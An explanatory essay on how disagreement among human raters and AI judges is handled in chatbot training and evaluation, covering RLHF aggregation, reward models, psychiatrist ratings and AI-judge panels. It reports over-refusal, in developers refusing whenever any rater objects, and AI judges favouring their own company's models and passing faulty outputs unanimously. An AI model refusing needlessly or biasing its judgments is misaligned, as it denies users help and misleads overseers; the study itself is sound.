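Neither kind of simulated juror normally hears the others' reasons. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this, saying they borrowed only the selection of jurors and the group decision from real juries. The lack of discussion may be tolerable in a dispute over values, and it avoids the dominant personalities that can sway a group. It is more serious when only one juror has noticed something. Krause's specialists could point out a lesion that two colleagues had missed, but if a model had predicted their first grades and taken a vote, the lesion would still have been missed.

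Letting language models discuss a case doesn't necessarily solve this. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) had models act out the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror wins over the others. The models reproduced the characters and the evidence but not the gradual changes of mind. The paper recommends checking whether an AI panel's final votes simply follow its first votes. That check is useful but incomplete, because jurors who were right at the start have no reason to change. A better test would give one juror a decisive fact that the others lack and see whether the verdict changes.

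## Preference data for chatbots: what voting and averaging do to disagreement

Chatbot developers seldom specify which raters' judgments the model should follow. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see a prompt with two possible answers and pick the one they think is better. The developer trains a reward model on many of these choices to score any answer, then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

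Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of answers A and B, the probability that a rater picks A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training sets the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

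A majority vote happens before any of this. Suppose three of four raters pick A. If the developer stores only the majority label, the data show one win for A, and training pushes the two scores apart. If the developer keeps all four choices, the gap between the scores that best fits the data is log 3, or 1.1 points, at which the formula gives A a 75% chance. Soft labels have the same effect on a classifier.

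Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) point out in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public preference datasets have either one rater per pair of answers or a single merged label. With one rater per pair there is no vote, but the reward model still averages the raters' views, because different people judge similar answers and the model can give each answer only one score.

A single score per answer also can't show why the gap between two answers is small. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, note that in a Bradley-Terry model, disagreement can appear only as a smaller gap. A gap of 1.1 could mean that all raters find A slightly better but choose inconsistently, or that three-quarters of them love A and a quarter consider it dangerous. The gap is zero both when raters split evenly and when they all find the two answers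 equally good.

### Why raters pick different answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined individual ratings from two datasets whose ratings had previously been public only in combined form. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether the one they preferred was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the helpfulness of each answer in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between a rater's two scores as a preference.

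A pair counted as diverging if raters favoured different answers and at least one of them had a significant preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who found it significantly better. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so developers who used it saw less disagreement than there had been among the raters.

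The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
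| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |

In one pair, the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. A vote on that pair mostly reflects whether the raters prefer long or short answers.

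Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual tastes rather than their errors. The figures for length and format make this plausible, but the list of causes has no category for rater error. Every cause describes the prompt or the answers, so a careless choice between a long answer and a short one would count as a disagreement about length.

The row for errors refers to faults in the chatbots' answers, such as invented facts, which some raters may have missed or thought unimportant. Xu, Santosh and Plank cite the study as showing that fewer than 25% of the disagreements are pure annotation error. They seem to confuse faults in the answers with mistakes by the raters. The minority is most likely to be right in pairs where an answer has such a fault. If three raters like a fluent answer and the fourth notices that it invents a fact, the majority label marks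 that answer as the better one.

### Reward models that miss the split

Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every individual label, then tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. Both kinds of model separated the two answers' scores almost as widely when raters had split as when they had agreed. One model, trained on the combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores, had an average gap of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a favourite, 1.34 when they were strongly split and 0.86 when most of them called the answers equal.

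Small gaps did not reliably mark disputed pairs in the Bradley-Terry models, so a developer could not use them as a warning. The researchers measured this with the AUC, here the probability that a model ranks a disputed pair as more disputed than an agreed pair. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, and training on every label made no real difference.

Distributional rewards worked better. In one version, the reward model gives each answer an average reward and a spread, which stands for the range of opinions about it. The difference between two answers then has a spread too. Zhang and colleagues treat a difference below 0.5 as a tie and one of 1.5 or more as a significant preference. For two answers with the same average reward, the spread of the difference changes the prediction completely:

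| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference either way | Significant preference either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 79% | 21% | Almost 0% |
| 2.0 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

A model with single scores would show a gap of zero in both rows.

The best distributional models distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones with an AUC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, about 0.16 higher than Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels. They were about as good as the Bradley-Terry models at predicting which answer raters preferred. They still can't flag disagreement reliably, since they would put a disputed pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order more than a third of the time. Bazaid and Zubiaga's classifiers did about as well at spotting disputed comments.

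A bell curve defined by an average and a spread also can't represent two opposing camps, because it has only one peak. The predictions in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) can have several. On HelpSteer2's disputed pairs, the paper's predictions were closer to the raters' spread of scores than single-score predictions were. The paper's predictions also had several peaks more often when the raters were polarised.

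Choices between pairs are not enough to learn the spread. As Fang and colleagues explain, the probability of picking A depends on the gap divided by the combined spread. A gap of 1 with a combined spread of 1 gives 84%, as does a gap of 2 with a combined spread of 2. Doubling every gap and spread would therefore leave the predictions unchanged.

They solve this by judging single answers against two fixed standards, such as "acceptable" and "good". Suppose these standards are at 0 and 1 on the reward scale. If 84% of people would place an answer above the lower standard and 50% above the higher one, its average reward is 1 and its spread is 1. If the first figure drops to 69%, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2, which means people disagree more about the answer.

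In Fang and colleagues' experiments, other reward models or language models supplied these extra judgments. The method improved both the reward models and the chatbots trained with them, but the spreads it learned may partly reflect the systems that made the judgments rather than differences between people.

### Which answer wins when people differ

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a Bradley-Terry model learns when something that affects the choices, such as who the rater is, is missing from the data. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the model ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores an answer by how often it beats the others:

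$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose that answer A leaves the grant out and answer B explains it, and that the answers are worth this much to users:

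| | 80% of users | 20% of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Answer B | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |

If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 80% of the comparisons. Training therefore scores A higher than B by log 4, or about 1.4 points, although B has the higher average utility. The gap would be the same if B were worth 1,000 to the low-income students, because a choice between two answers shows which one a person prefers but not how strongly.

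The Borda count picks the majority's favourite when there are two answers, but it may not when there are three or more. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The Borda count gives a colour one win each time a person prefers it to another colour. Red gets 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though three of the five people put blue first.

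Nobody ranks red last, but two people rank blue last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this preference for compromise may help explain why some chatbots' answers feel like "the safe average". Averaging can therefore protect a minority from an answer it dislikes, though it can also override the minority.

Red's victory also depends on green, which nobody ranks first. Without green, blue beats red three to two. In a real dataset, the options are whatever answers the developer's models generated, so adding a few weak answers could change which of the good ones wins.

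Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences. If blue's three supporters pretended to prefer green to red, blue would have 6 wins, green 5 and red 4.

The averaging is harmless when the differences between people amount to the same random noise for every answer, because the ranking then matches average utility. It can go wrong when one answer divides people much more than another, as the explanation of the grant does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. They also don't insist that average utility is always the right goal, since it can mean catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, which "could be quite dangerous".

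### What inconsistent choices reveal

People who hardly care which answer they get may choose inconsistently, so the consistency of their choices gives some information about how strongly they feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a model in which each user has their own Bradley-Terry formula. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β controls how reliably users pick the answer they value more.

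Dividing the grant example's utilities by 10 puts them on this scale. The well-off users then value A only 0.1 more than B, and with β at 5 they pick A 62% of the time. The low-income students pick B more than 99% of the time. A gets 49.9% of all choices, so B narrowly wins. With β at 20, the well-off users pick A 88% of the time, and A wins easily.

This effect isn't reliable. Gölz and colleagues define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. If β is 5, a chatbot would in some situations deliver only about 40% of the achievable average utility.

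For large β, the distortion of standard RLHF is at least about twice this minimum. It can grow exponentially with β when training also keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour, as it usually does. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. It would always pick blue in the colour example, but it would still leave out the Pell Grant if most choices favoured omitting it. These figures are all worst cases, and the theorems don't show how close real preference data come to them.

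### Scoring an answer by its harshest judges

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of utilities. A developer can inspect the answers with the widest ranges, or score each answer by the bottom of its range instead of its average. Zhang and colleagues later tested similar distributional rewards.

They tested this on data in which half of the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. For prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Scoring answers by the bottom of the range cut this to 13% in the better of two versions, which remained nearly as good at judging helpfulness. When they used the average of the range instead, both versions did worse than the standard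 model, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring.

The hidden difference in this test was between two sets of instructions, so the test is only indirect evidence about people with different values. Using the bottom of the range means that the strongest objection determines the result, as when a clinic recalls every woman flagged by at least one radiologist. That makes sense for dangerous answers, but it wouldn't help the low-income students, because both answers in the grant example are worth nothing to somebody and so have the same worst case.

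### What a rating is for

Whether a vote loses anything important depends on why the developer asked the raters. Coyne describes views on which raters provide evidence, exercise authority, or simply extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. Each view calls for a different response to dissent.

| View of a rating | Who should rate | What to do with dissent |
|---|---|---|
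| Extension of the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Treat it as noise, and overrule raters who depart from the designers' view |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Usually settle it by vote |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Keep the proportions, because they are what the project wants to measure |
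| Authority | A random or representative sample | Settle it by a fair procedure, possibly a majority vote, and don't remove raters for dissenting |

Coyne finds the extension view in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and they screened raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them. That same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which fits the evidence view better.

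A developer could reasonably treat ratings differently for different questions. Coyne would treat ratings of a medication dose as evidence about a fact, and ratings of an offensive song lyric as evidence about a community's standards. The company may decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral. But raters should have authority over whether the chatbot takes a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuses to answer, because the public has a stake in that decision.

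Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate ratings for each kind of question. The causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identify support this advice. An invented fact and an unwelcome bulleted list need different treatment, but both affect which response a rater prefers, and the reward model receives only that preference.

Coyne uses Condorcet's reasoning to defend settling factual questions by vote. The vote counts are still worth keeping, because split votes are much less reliable than unanimous ones.

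A project can also undermine its own purpose by recruiting a diverse group of raters and then averaging away their differences. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) comes close to this. It trains reward models for particular countries, but gives a rating less weight when a global reward model strongly favours the answer that the local rater rejected, on the grounds that a larger conflict is more likely to reflect a mistake. That may be true of careless raters, but if people in a country differ sharply from the global average on some subject, their ratings on that subject will lose the most weight.

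### Do raters have preferences to report?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question the assumption behind all of these views that a rating reflects what the rater thinks. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. In PRISM, a set of chatbot ratings, one person gave the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a set of ratings of how harmful prompts are, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

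Such extremes are unusual, but smaller changes are common. When the same person rated two PluriHarms prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. Similarly, Abercrombie and colleagues found that raters changed about a quarter of their labels after two weeks.

Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the labels more permissive and doesn't cancel out. However, the scale may explain part of the pattern, because someone who gives almost every dangerous prompt 100 has no room to vary upwards and will look very consistent. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent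 raters would produce a better reward model.

A consistent rater may also understand the question differently from everyone else. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Building a separate reward model for each of them would treat a misunderstanding as a difference in values.

Ghafouri and colleagues would keep RLHF, but they would drop or discount ratings that don't reflect an opinion, repair unclear questions and keep the differences that remain. Telling these cases apart requires individual ratings and some repeated items, so a project that stores only majority labels can't do it.

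### Answers that lose but are still acceptable

Making people choose between answers can hide agreement as well as disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot answers to 107 prompts about local issues. Three people judged three answers to each prompt and could accept any number of them. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had majority support. Training on a single winner would discard the other acceptable answers.

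Chua and colleagues illustrate the idea with the question of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Either year can be a sensible answer.

They interpret the 79% as a sign of several valid cultural outlooks, but that figure alone isn't enough evidence. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On using Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted a practical answer about corporate life, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business habits.

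The study gives more convincing evidence that forced choices discard information. In 70% of cases, a person accepted more than one answer to the same prompt, so many answers that would lose a comparison were still acceptable to the person choosing. A reward model trained only on the winners cannot distinguish a good second choice from an answer that people would reject.

### One answer still has to go out

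Xu, Santosh and Plank make the most ambitious case for keeping disagreement. They argue that human label variation is a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it embodies the diversity of human values, and that developers should preserve it even when doing so doesn't improve a model's performance. They want developers to recruit raters who reflect the population the system will serve, publish each rater's choices, and collect scores and written judgments as well as choices between two responses.

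This argument supports keeping the records more than it supports valuing every split in them. Human label variation excludes mistakes by definition, but Xu, Santosh and Plank acknowledge that the two are still hard to tell apart in practice. A split that appears only because raters understood "helpful" differently has little value in itself, although the record of it can help a developer fix the question.

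The main practical objection is that a deployed system must still act one way, since a chatbot can't both refuse a request and carry it out. Xu, Santosh and Plank accept this and compare it to a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote and publishes the dissenting opinions. Later judges can use the reasoning in those dissents. Developers could likewise adopt one policy and keep the raters' objections to consult when they review the policy.

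On many questions that divide raters, a chatbot has more freedom than a court. It can adjust the length of its answer to the user, ask what an ambiguous prompt means, or mention the Pell Grant in one sentence that well-off students can quickly read past. But common evaluation methods can penalise this flexibility. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge pairs of answers from MultiPref, it picked a winner for 74% of the pairs that raters disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on. They also checked the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as its judge. Chatbots that asked the user to clarify an ambiguous prompt lost in five of six cases. When one chatbot complied and another refused, the one that complied always won.

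Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks. That would stop the benchmarks from penalising a defensible policy, but developers would still have to choose a policy. Some have their chatbot refuse whenever any rater thinks it should, which prevents some harm but causes many needless refusals. A developer who stored only the majority label couldn't apply this rule or estimate how many needless refusals it would cause.

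## Disagreement as a signal that a case needs more than one overseer

Before anyone settles on an answer, records of dissent can also show which cases are too uncertain to leave to one overseer, meaning a single person or AI system that decides whether an AI's output is acceptable.

For factual questions, the argument needs only arithmetic. Suppose 12 engineers check whether a program has a security hole, and 4 of them disagree with the other 8. If the 8 are right, a third of the panel is wrong. If the 4 are right, two-thirds of it is wrong. An engineer picked at random is therefore wrong with a probability of at least one third, whether or not the hole exists. In general, if a share $m$ of the panel dissents from the majority on a yes-or-no question,

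$$P(\text{a random member is wrong}) \ge m$$

Across a set of cases, two raters' average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree, because whenever they give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of tuberculosis diagnosis in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues 25% of the time, so on average they were wrong at least 12.5% of the time.

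This is only a minimum error rate. Two people who answer by tossing coins disagree half the time, which gives a minimum of 25%, but they are wrong 50% of the time. The minimum applies to a random member of the panel, so a specialist with a good record may have a lower error rate.

The case for a second overseer is different on questions of values, which may have no correct answer. If people split 60 to 40 over whether a chatbot should joke about religion, a single overseer settles the dispute by giving a personal view. The record then shows only a yes or no, so readers can't tell that people disagreed.

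Agreement doesn't show that one overseer is enough, because $m$ is zero whether the raters are all right or all share the same mistake, such as believing that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

### Three psychiatrists, three standards

Hiring an expert doesn't remove the problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists separately rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. They rated every answer on eight factors, using the same rubric. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the writer described it, and four language models each answered 90 of them.

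The raters' intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the factor, below the usual minimum of 0.40. On one factor, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which means they agreed less than expected by chance. Some raters were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

The three psychiatrists agreed least on suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer could do the most damage, and most on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent way of judging the answers. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural context.

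Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that neither averaging nor more raters can resolve it. The interviews support the claim that it is principled, but with only one psychiatrist for each approach, it is hard to tell a clinical philosophy from one person's habits. Correlations can also be low because most of the answers are about equally good. Some versions of the correlation also fall when one rater is stricter than the others, which a project could partly correct.

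Some of the dispute is probably factual too. Firmly telling a suicidal person to call a crisis line either makes them safer or doesn't, even if nobody can tell which from a single message. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance, so a coherent approach can still be wrong about what helps.

In either case, if a company hired just one of these psychiatrists, the choice of psychiatrist would largely determine how its chatbot responds to suicidal users. The company would have a full set of expert labels and no sign that two other experts would have scored the answers differently.

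### How far AI safety researchers agree

Experts in AI safety disagree about research proposals almost as often as they agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge such proposals by comparing their judgments with human ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their differences and revised their scores.

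Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as the researchers in the other pair. Random choices would match 50% of the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Only the judgments that researchers were strongly confident in afterwards did clearly better than chance. Even the rise from 59% to 68% could easily be luck, since each figure comes from fewer than 80 comparisons.

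If one proposal in each pair really is better, agreement of 53% means the researchers were wrong on at least 23.5% of the pairs on average. The true figure is probably higher. Equally good researchers who made errors independently would agree this often if each were wrong on 38% of the pairs.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with those labels 77% of the time. The best model they tried, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. This filtering is a sensible way to get usable labels, but passing the test would show only that a model can judge the clearer cases.

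### Predicting disagreement from the case itself

A clinic would save money if it could predict which patients need a second opinion. Raghu and colleagues trained models to do this from eye photographs, for the same diabetic eye disease that Krause's specialists graded. For more than 20% of the photographs, doctors' grades differed on whether the patient should be referred to a specialist.

One of their measures of disagreement is the probability that two grades picked at random from those a photograph received will differ. If $p_k$ is the share of doctors who chose grade $k$,

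$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

This is zero when the doctors are unanimous, 0.18 when they split 90 to 10, and 0.5 when they split evenly between two grades.

Raghu and colleagues trained a model to predict $U$ directly, rather than predicting the share of doctors who will choose each grade and then calculating $U$ from those shares. They proved that direct prediction is more accurate when doctors have information that the model isn't given, such as the patient's medical history.

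Suppose that, for each of two kinds of photograph, half of all doctors answer "diseased" and half answer "healthy". For the first kind, the patient's history settles the question, so all the doctors who see a given patient agree. For the second, the history doesn't help, and the doctors split evenly on every patient.

| Photograph | Predicted shares | Disagreement calculated from the shares | Actual disagreement |
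|---|---|---|---|
| History settles the question | 50% / 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| History doesn't help | 50% / 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model that predicts shares can't separate the two kinds, because it sees only the photograph and the shares are the same. A model that learns from the disagreement itself can, provided that the photographs look different in some way. If $x$ is the photograph, the two-step method overestimates disagreement by

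$$U\big(\mathbb{E}[p \mid x]\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[U(p) \mid x\big] = \sum_k \text{Var}(p_k \mid x)$$

For the first kind of photograph, each share is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25. The variances for the two grades add up to 0.5, which is the whole error in the table.

The direct model's advantage was modest on real photographs. Its AUC for identifying photographs on which doctors disagreed was 78.1%, compared with 76.6% for the best two-step model. For identifying those with widely spread grades, the figures were 74.8% and 70.6%. The advantage was larger on artificially blurred pictures of house numbers (88.0% to 75.8%), even though nothing was hidden from the model, so hidden information is not the only reason the direct method works better.

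These scores are higher than the 0.64 that Bazaid and Zubiaga's classifiers reached for disputed comments. This may be because a blurred or borderline photograph looks difficult, while a comment can be clear and still divide people. But the direct model would still put a disputed photograph and an agreed one in the wrong order about a fifth of the time.

Predicting disagreement also differs from predicting error. If every doctor mistakes the same lesion for dust, a perfect model will predict no disagreement, and the patient will get no second opinion. Raghu and colleagues found that their direct models were better than the two-step ones at identifying photographs where a doctor's grade differed from a grade that doctors had agreed on through discussion. That is closer to predicting error, although the set of photographs was small.

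### When AI judges disagree

Developers now often have several AI models judge the same output and take a vote. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tested how well disagreement within such a panel reveals its mistakes, using five benchmarks and panels of 5 to 17 AI judges. Averaged over the benchmarks, the majority was wrong on about 27% of all items, and on about 20% of the half with the least divided votes. Split votes are therefore a fairly weak warning that the majority is wrong.

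The paper's method, SCUR, looks for other signs of trouble without needing the right answers. It estimates how evenly the panel is divided after allowing for each judge's habits, and compares each judge's confidence with what the other judges' answers would predict. If the data allow, it also checks whether the judges' preferences shift when the two answers appear in the opposite order or the rubric is reworded. The error rate was about 15% on the half of the items that SCUR rated safest.

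SCUR's main advantage is on items that would pass a vote count. In one case, the judges all preferred answer A, but the human label favoured B. SCUR rated the item very risky because the judges' preferences depended heavily on the order of the answers. Among items where at least 80% of the judges agreed, SCUR separated wrong verdicts from right ones better than the four other methods on all five benchmarks, though the results for the two small benchmarks were unstable.

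A panel that gives the same wrong answer under every ordering and rubric would still get a low risk score, and Ba and colleagues warn against treating a low score as a guarantee. Some of the answers counted as errors may also be differences in taste, because one of the benchmarks scores the judges against human preferences.

In *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, Wawer and Chudziak tried to use AI disagreement to find posts that people disagree about. They gave one language model five roles, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and had each version decide whether to remove 600 posts from a hate speech dataset. The versions reached different verdicts on 74% of the posts, and people did disagree more about those posts than about the rest. But a moderation team that reviewed all of them would save only about a quarter of its work. A simpler rule, based only on how much the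 versions diverged, caught 92% of the posts that people contested, more than the rule based on verdicts did. However, a larger share of the posts it sent to review were uncontested, so its F1 was lower (0.50 compared with 0.55).

Human raters also disagreed much less on posts where the versions agreed for different reasons than on posts where they agreed for similar reasons (the standard deviation of the human ratings was 0.36 compared with 0.67). Only 23 posts were in the similar-reasons group, so this needs a larger test. The result is plausible, though, because several separate arguments for a verdict are better evidence than one argument repeated five times.

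### Judges that repeat one another's mistakes

A second judge helps only if it is right where the first one is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a cheap judge that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no text. Despite their different designs, on the items Jev got wrong with the most confidence, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's. If their errors were independent, about 50.3% would have matched.

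Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of these language models therefore gained little. Even with the best possible thresholds, chosen in hindsight, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

The 96% may overstate the shared mistakes, because Rao and Callison-Burch count any departure from the human labels as an error. On graded criteria such as essay quality, the AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, and most of them gave lower scores than people did. The AI judges may all be misjudging the essays, or the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out.

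Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had better results with the same cheap judge in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. When Jev's verdict was uncertain, they passed the case to GPT-6, a far more expensive model that reasons before it answers. On 570 pairs of answers from two new sets of tasks, this combination was exactly as accurate as GPT-6 alone and cost a quarter less, although it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6.

The difference probably comes from the tasks. Jev's accuracy was close to GPT-6's when a judge could read the verdict off the text, but well below it in mathematics, code and logic, where the judge has to work the answer out. On those tasks, GPT-6's verdicts added information that Jev's lacked. Li and colleagues also found that Jev's confidence was a less reliable sign of accuracy when the wrong answer was written more elaborately. Jev often gave wrong verdicts with high confidence in those cases,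 so they were less likely to reach GPT-6.

### Faults that pass unanimously

A small medical study lets us count the errors that a rule based on split votes would miss. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed the second half of the user's last message from 50 health conversations and had four AI models respond. A response was good if it mentioned the missing information, asked about it or was suitably cautious. Four AI judges and two independent clinicians then decided whether 50 of the responses met that standard. The table compares the judges' votes with the stricter clinician's verdicts.

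| AI judges who accepted the response | Responses | Overconfident, according to the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| One, two or three | 13 | 10 |
| All four | 31 | 8 |

Split votes were a strong warning here, since the clinician rejected 10 of the 13 responses with split votes. But if the clinician had reviewed only those responses, 8 of the 24 overconfident responses would have passed with unanimous approval. By the more lenient clinician's standard, 5 of 15 would have passed, also a third.

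Adding judges did not make the verdicts more valid. When a response needed acceptance from at least two of the four judges, 16 responses passed that the stricter clinician had rejected. Grok 4.3, the strictest judge, passed 9 such responses on its own, and requiring all four judges to agree reduced that only to 8. With 50 responses and eight rules to compare, these results are a reason to test stricter rules, but they don't prove that stricter rules work better. The clinicians also disagreed with each other on 13 of the 50 responses, and some of the shortened messages were odd tests because they were cut off mid-word.

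The choice of judges also matters. GPT-5.5 accepted 86% of its own responses, while the other three judges accepted 70% of them on average. Some of that gap reflects GPT-5.5's general leniency, but Afrasyab found that judges tended to favour models from their own company even after accounting for leniency.

Suppose, as in the earlier figures, that 10 of 1,000 outputs have a hard-to-see fault, and that each of three independent human raters notices such a fault 30% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs. If any flag sends an output to review, a team can expect to review about 36 outputs, including 6 or 7 of the faulty ones. The raters unanimously pass the other 3 or 4 faulty outputs.

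Those remaining faults are hard to find because they are spread over about 964 unflagged outputs, or roughly one fault per 280 outputs. If the team also reviewed 36 of these outputs at random, it would have only about a 12% chance of including even one fault, so a small random check that finds nothing is weak evidence that the unanimous approvals are sound. If the raters all miss the same faults, 7 of the 10 faults go unflagged instead of 3 or 4.

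### What to do when the disagreement persists

Some disagreements remain after raters have rechecked the case, clarified the instructions and talked it over. By then they have spent a good deal of time on it. In the TASTE study, researchers took 90 minutes to score proposals for five research questions and another 60 to discuss them with a partner.

The best next step depends on why they disagree. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the causes.

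| Cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight given to importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
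| Other | 19% |

Discussion should settle about a quarter of these disagreements, in which one person had missed a passage or an earlier paper that the other could point to. Another 44% are disputes about unknown facts or priorities, which are more likely to last.

New evidence is the best way to settle a factual dispute because it can show who is right. If two researchers disagree about whether a technique will generalise, somebody can run the experiment. But experiments take time and money, sometimes more than the decision is worth. Evidence can also arrive too late. The effects of a chatbot's answer on a depressed user may take months to appear, and the company has to decide before then how the chatbot should respond.

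A project team can also bring in someone with different expertise. A fourth psychiatrist with the same training might only change the vote count, while a crisis-line worker may know how people react to a given reply. However, specialists are expensive, and the newcomer may add another point of view instead of settling the dispute. The team also has to decide how much weight to give the newcomer's opinion, which is difficult if the original raters can't judge that person's expertise.

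Taking the cautious option makes sense when one mistake is much worse than the other and the cautious choice is clear. A company that isn't sure whether a program has a security hole can delay its release, though it loses time and occasionally makes a needless repair. In mental health, the cautious choice is less clear. Jafari and colleagues point out that a chatbot that refuses to engage with somebody in a crisis may leave that person feeling dismissed or without a link to help. So people who disagree about the right answer may also disagree about which answer is the cautious one.

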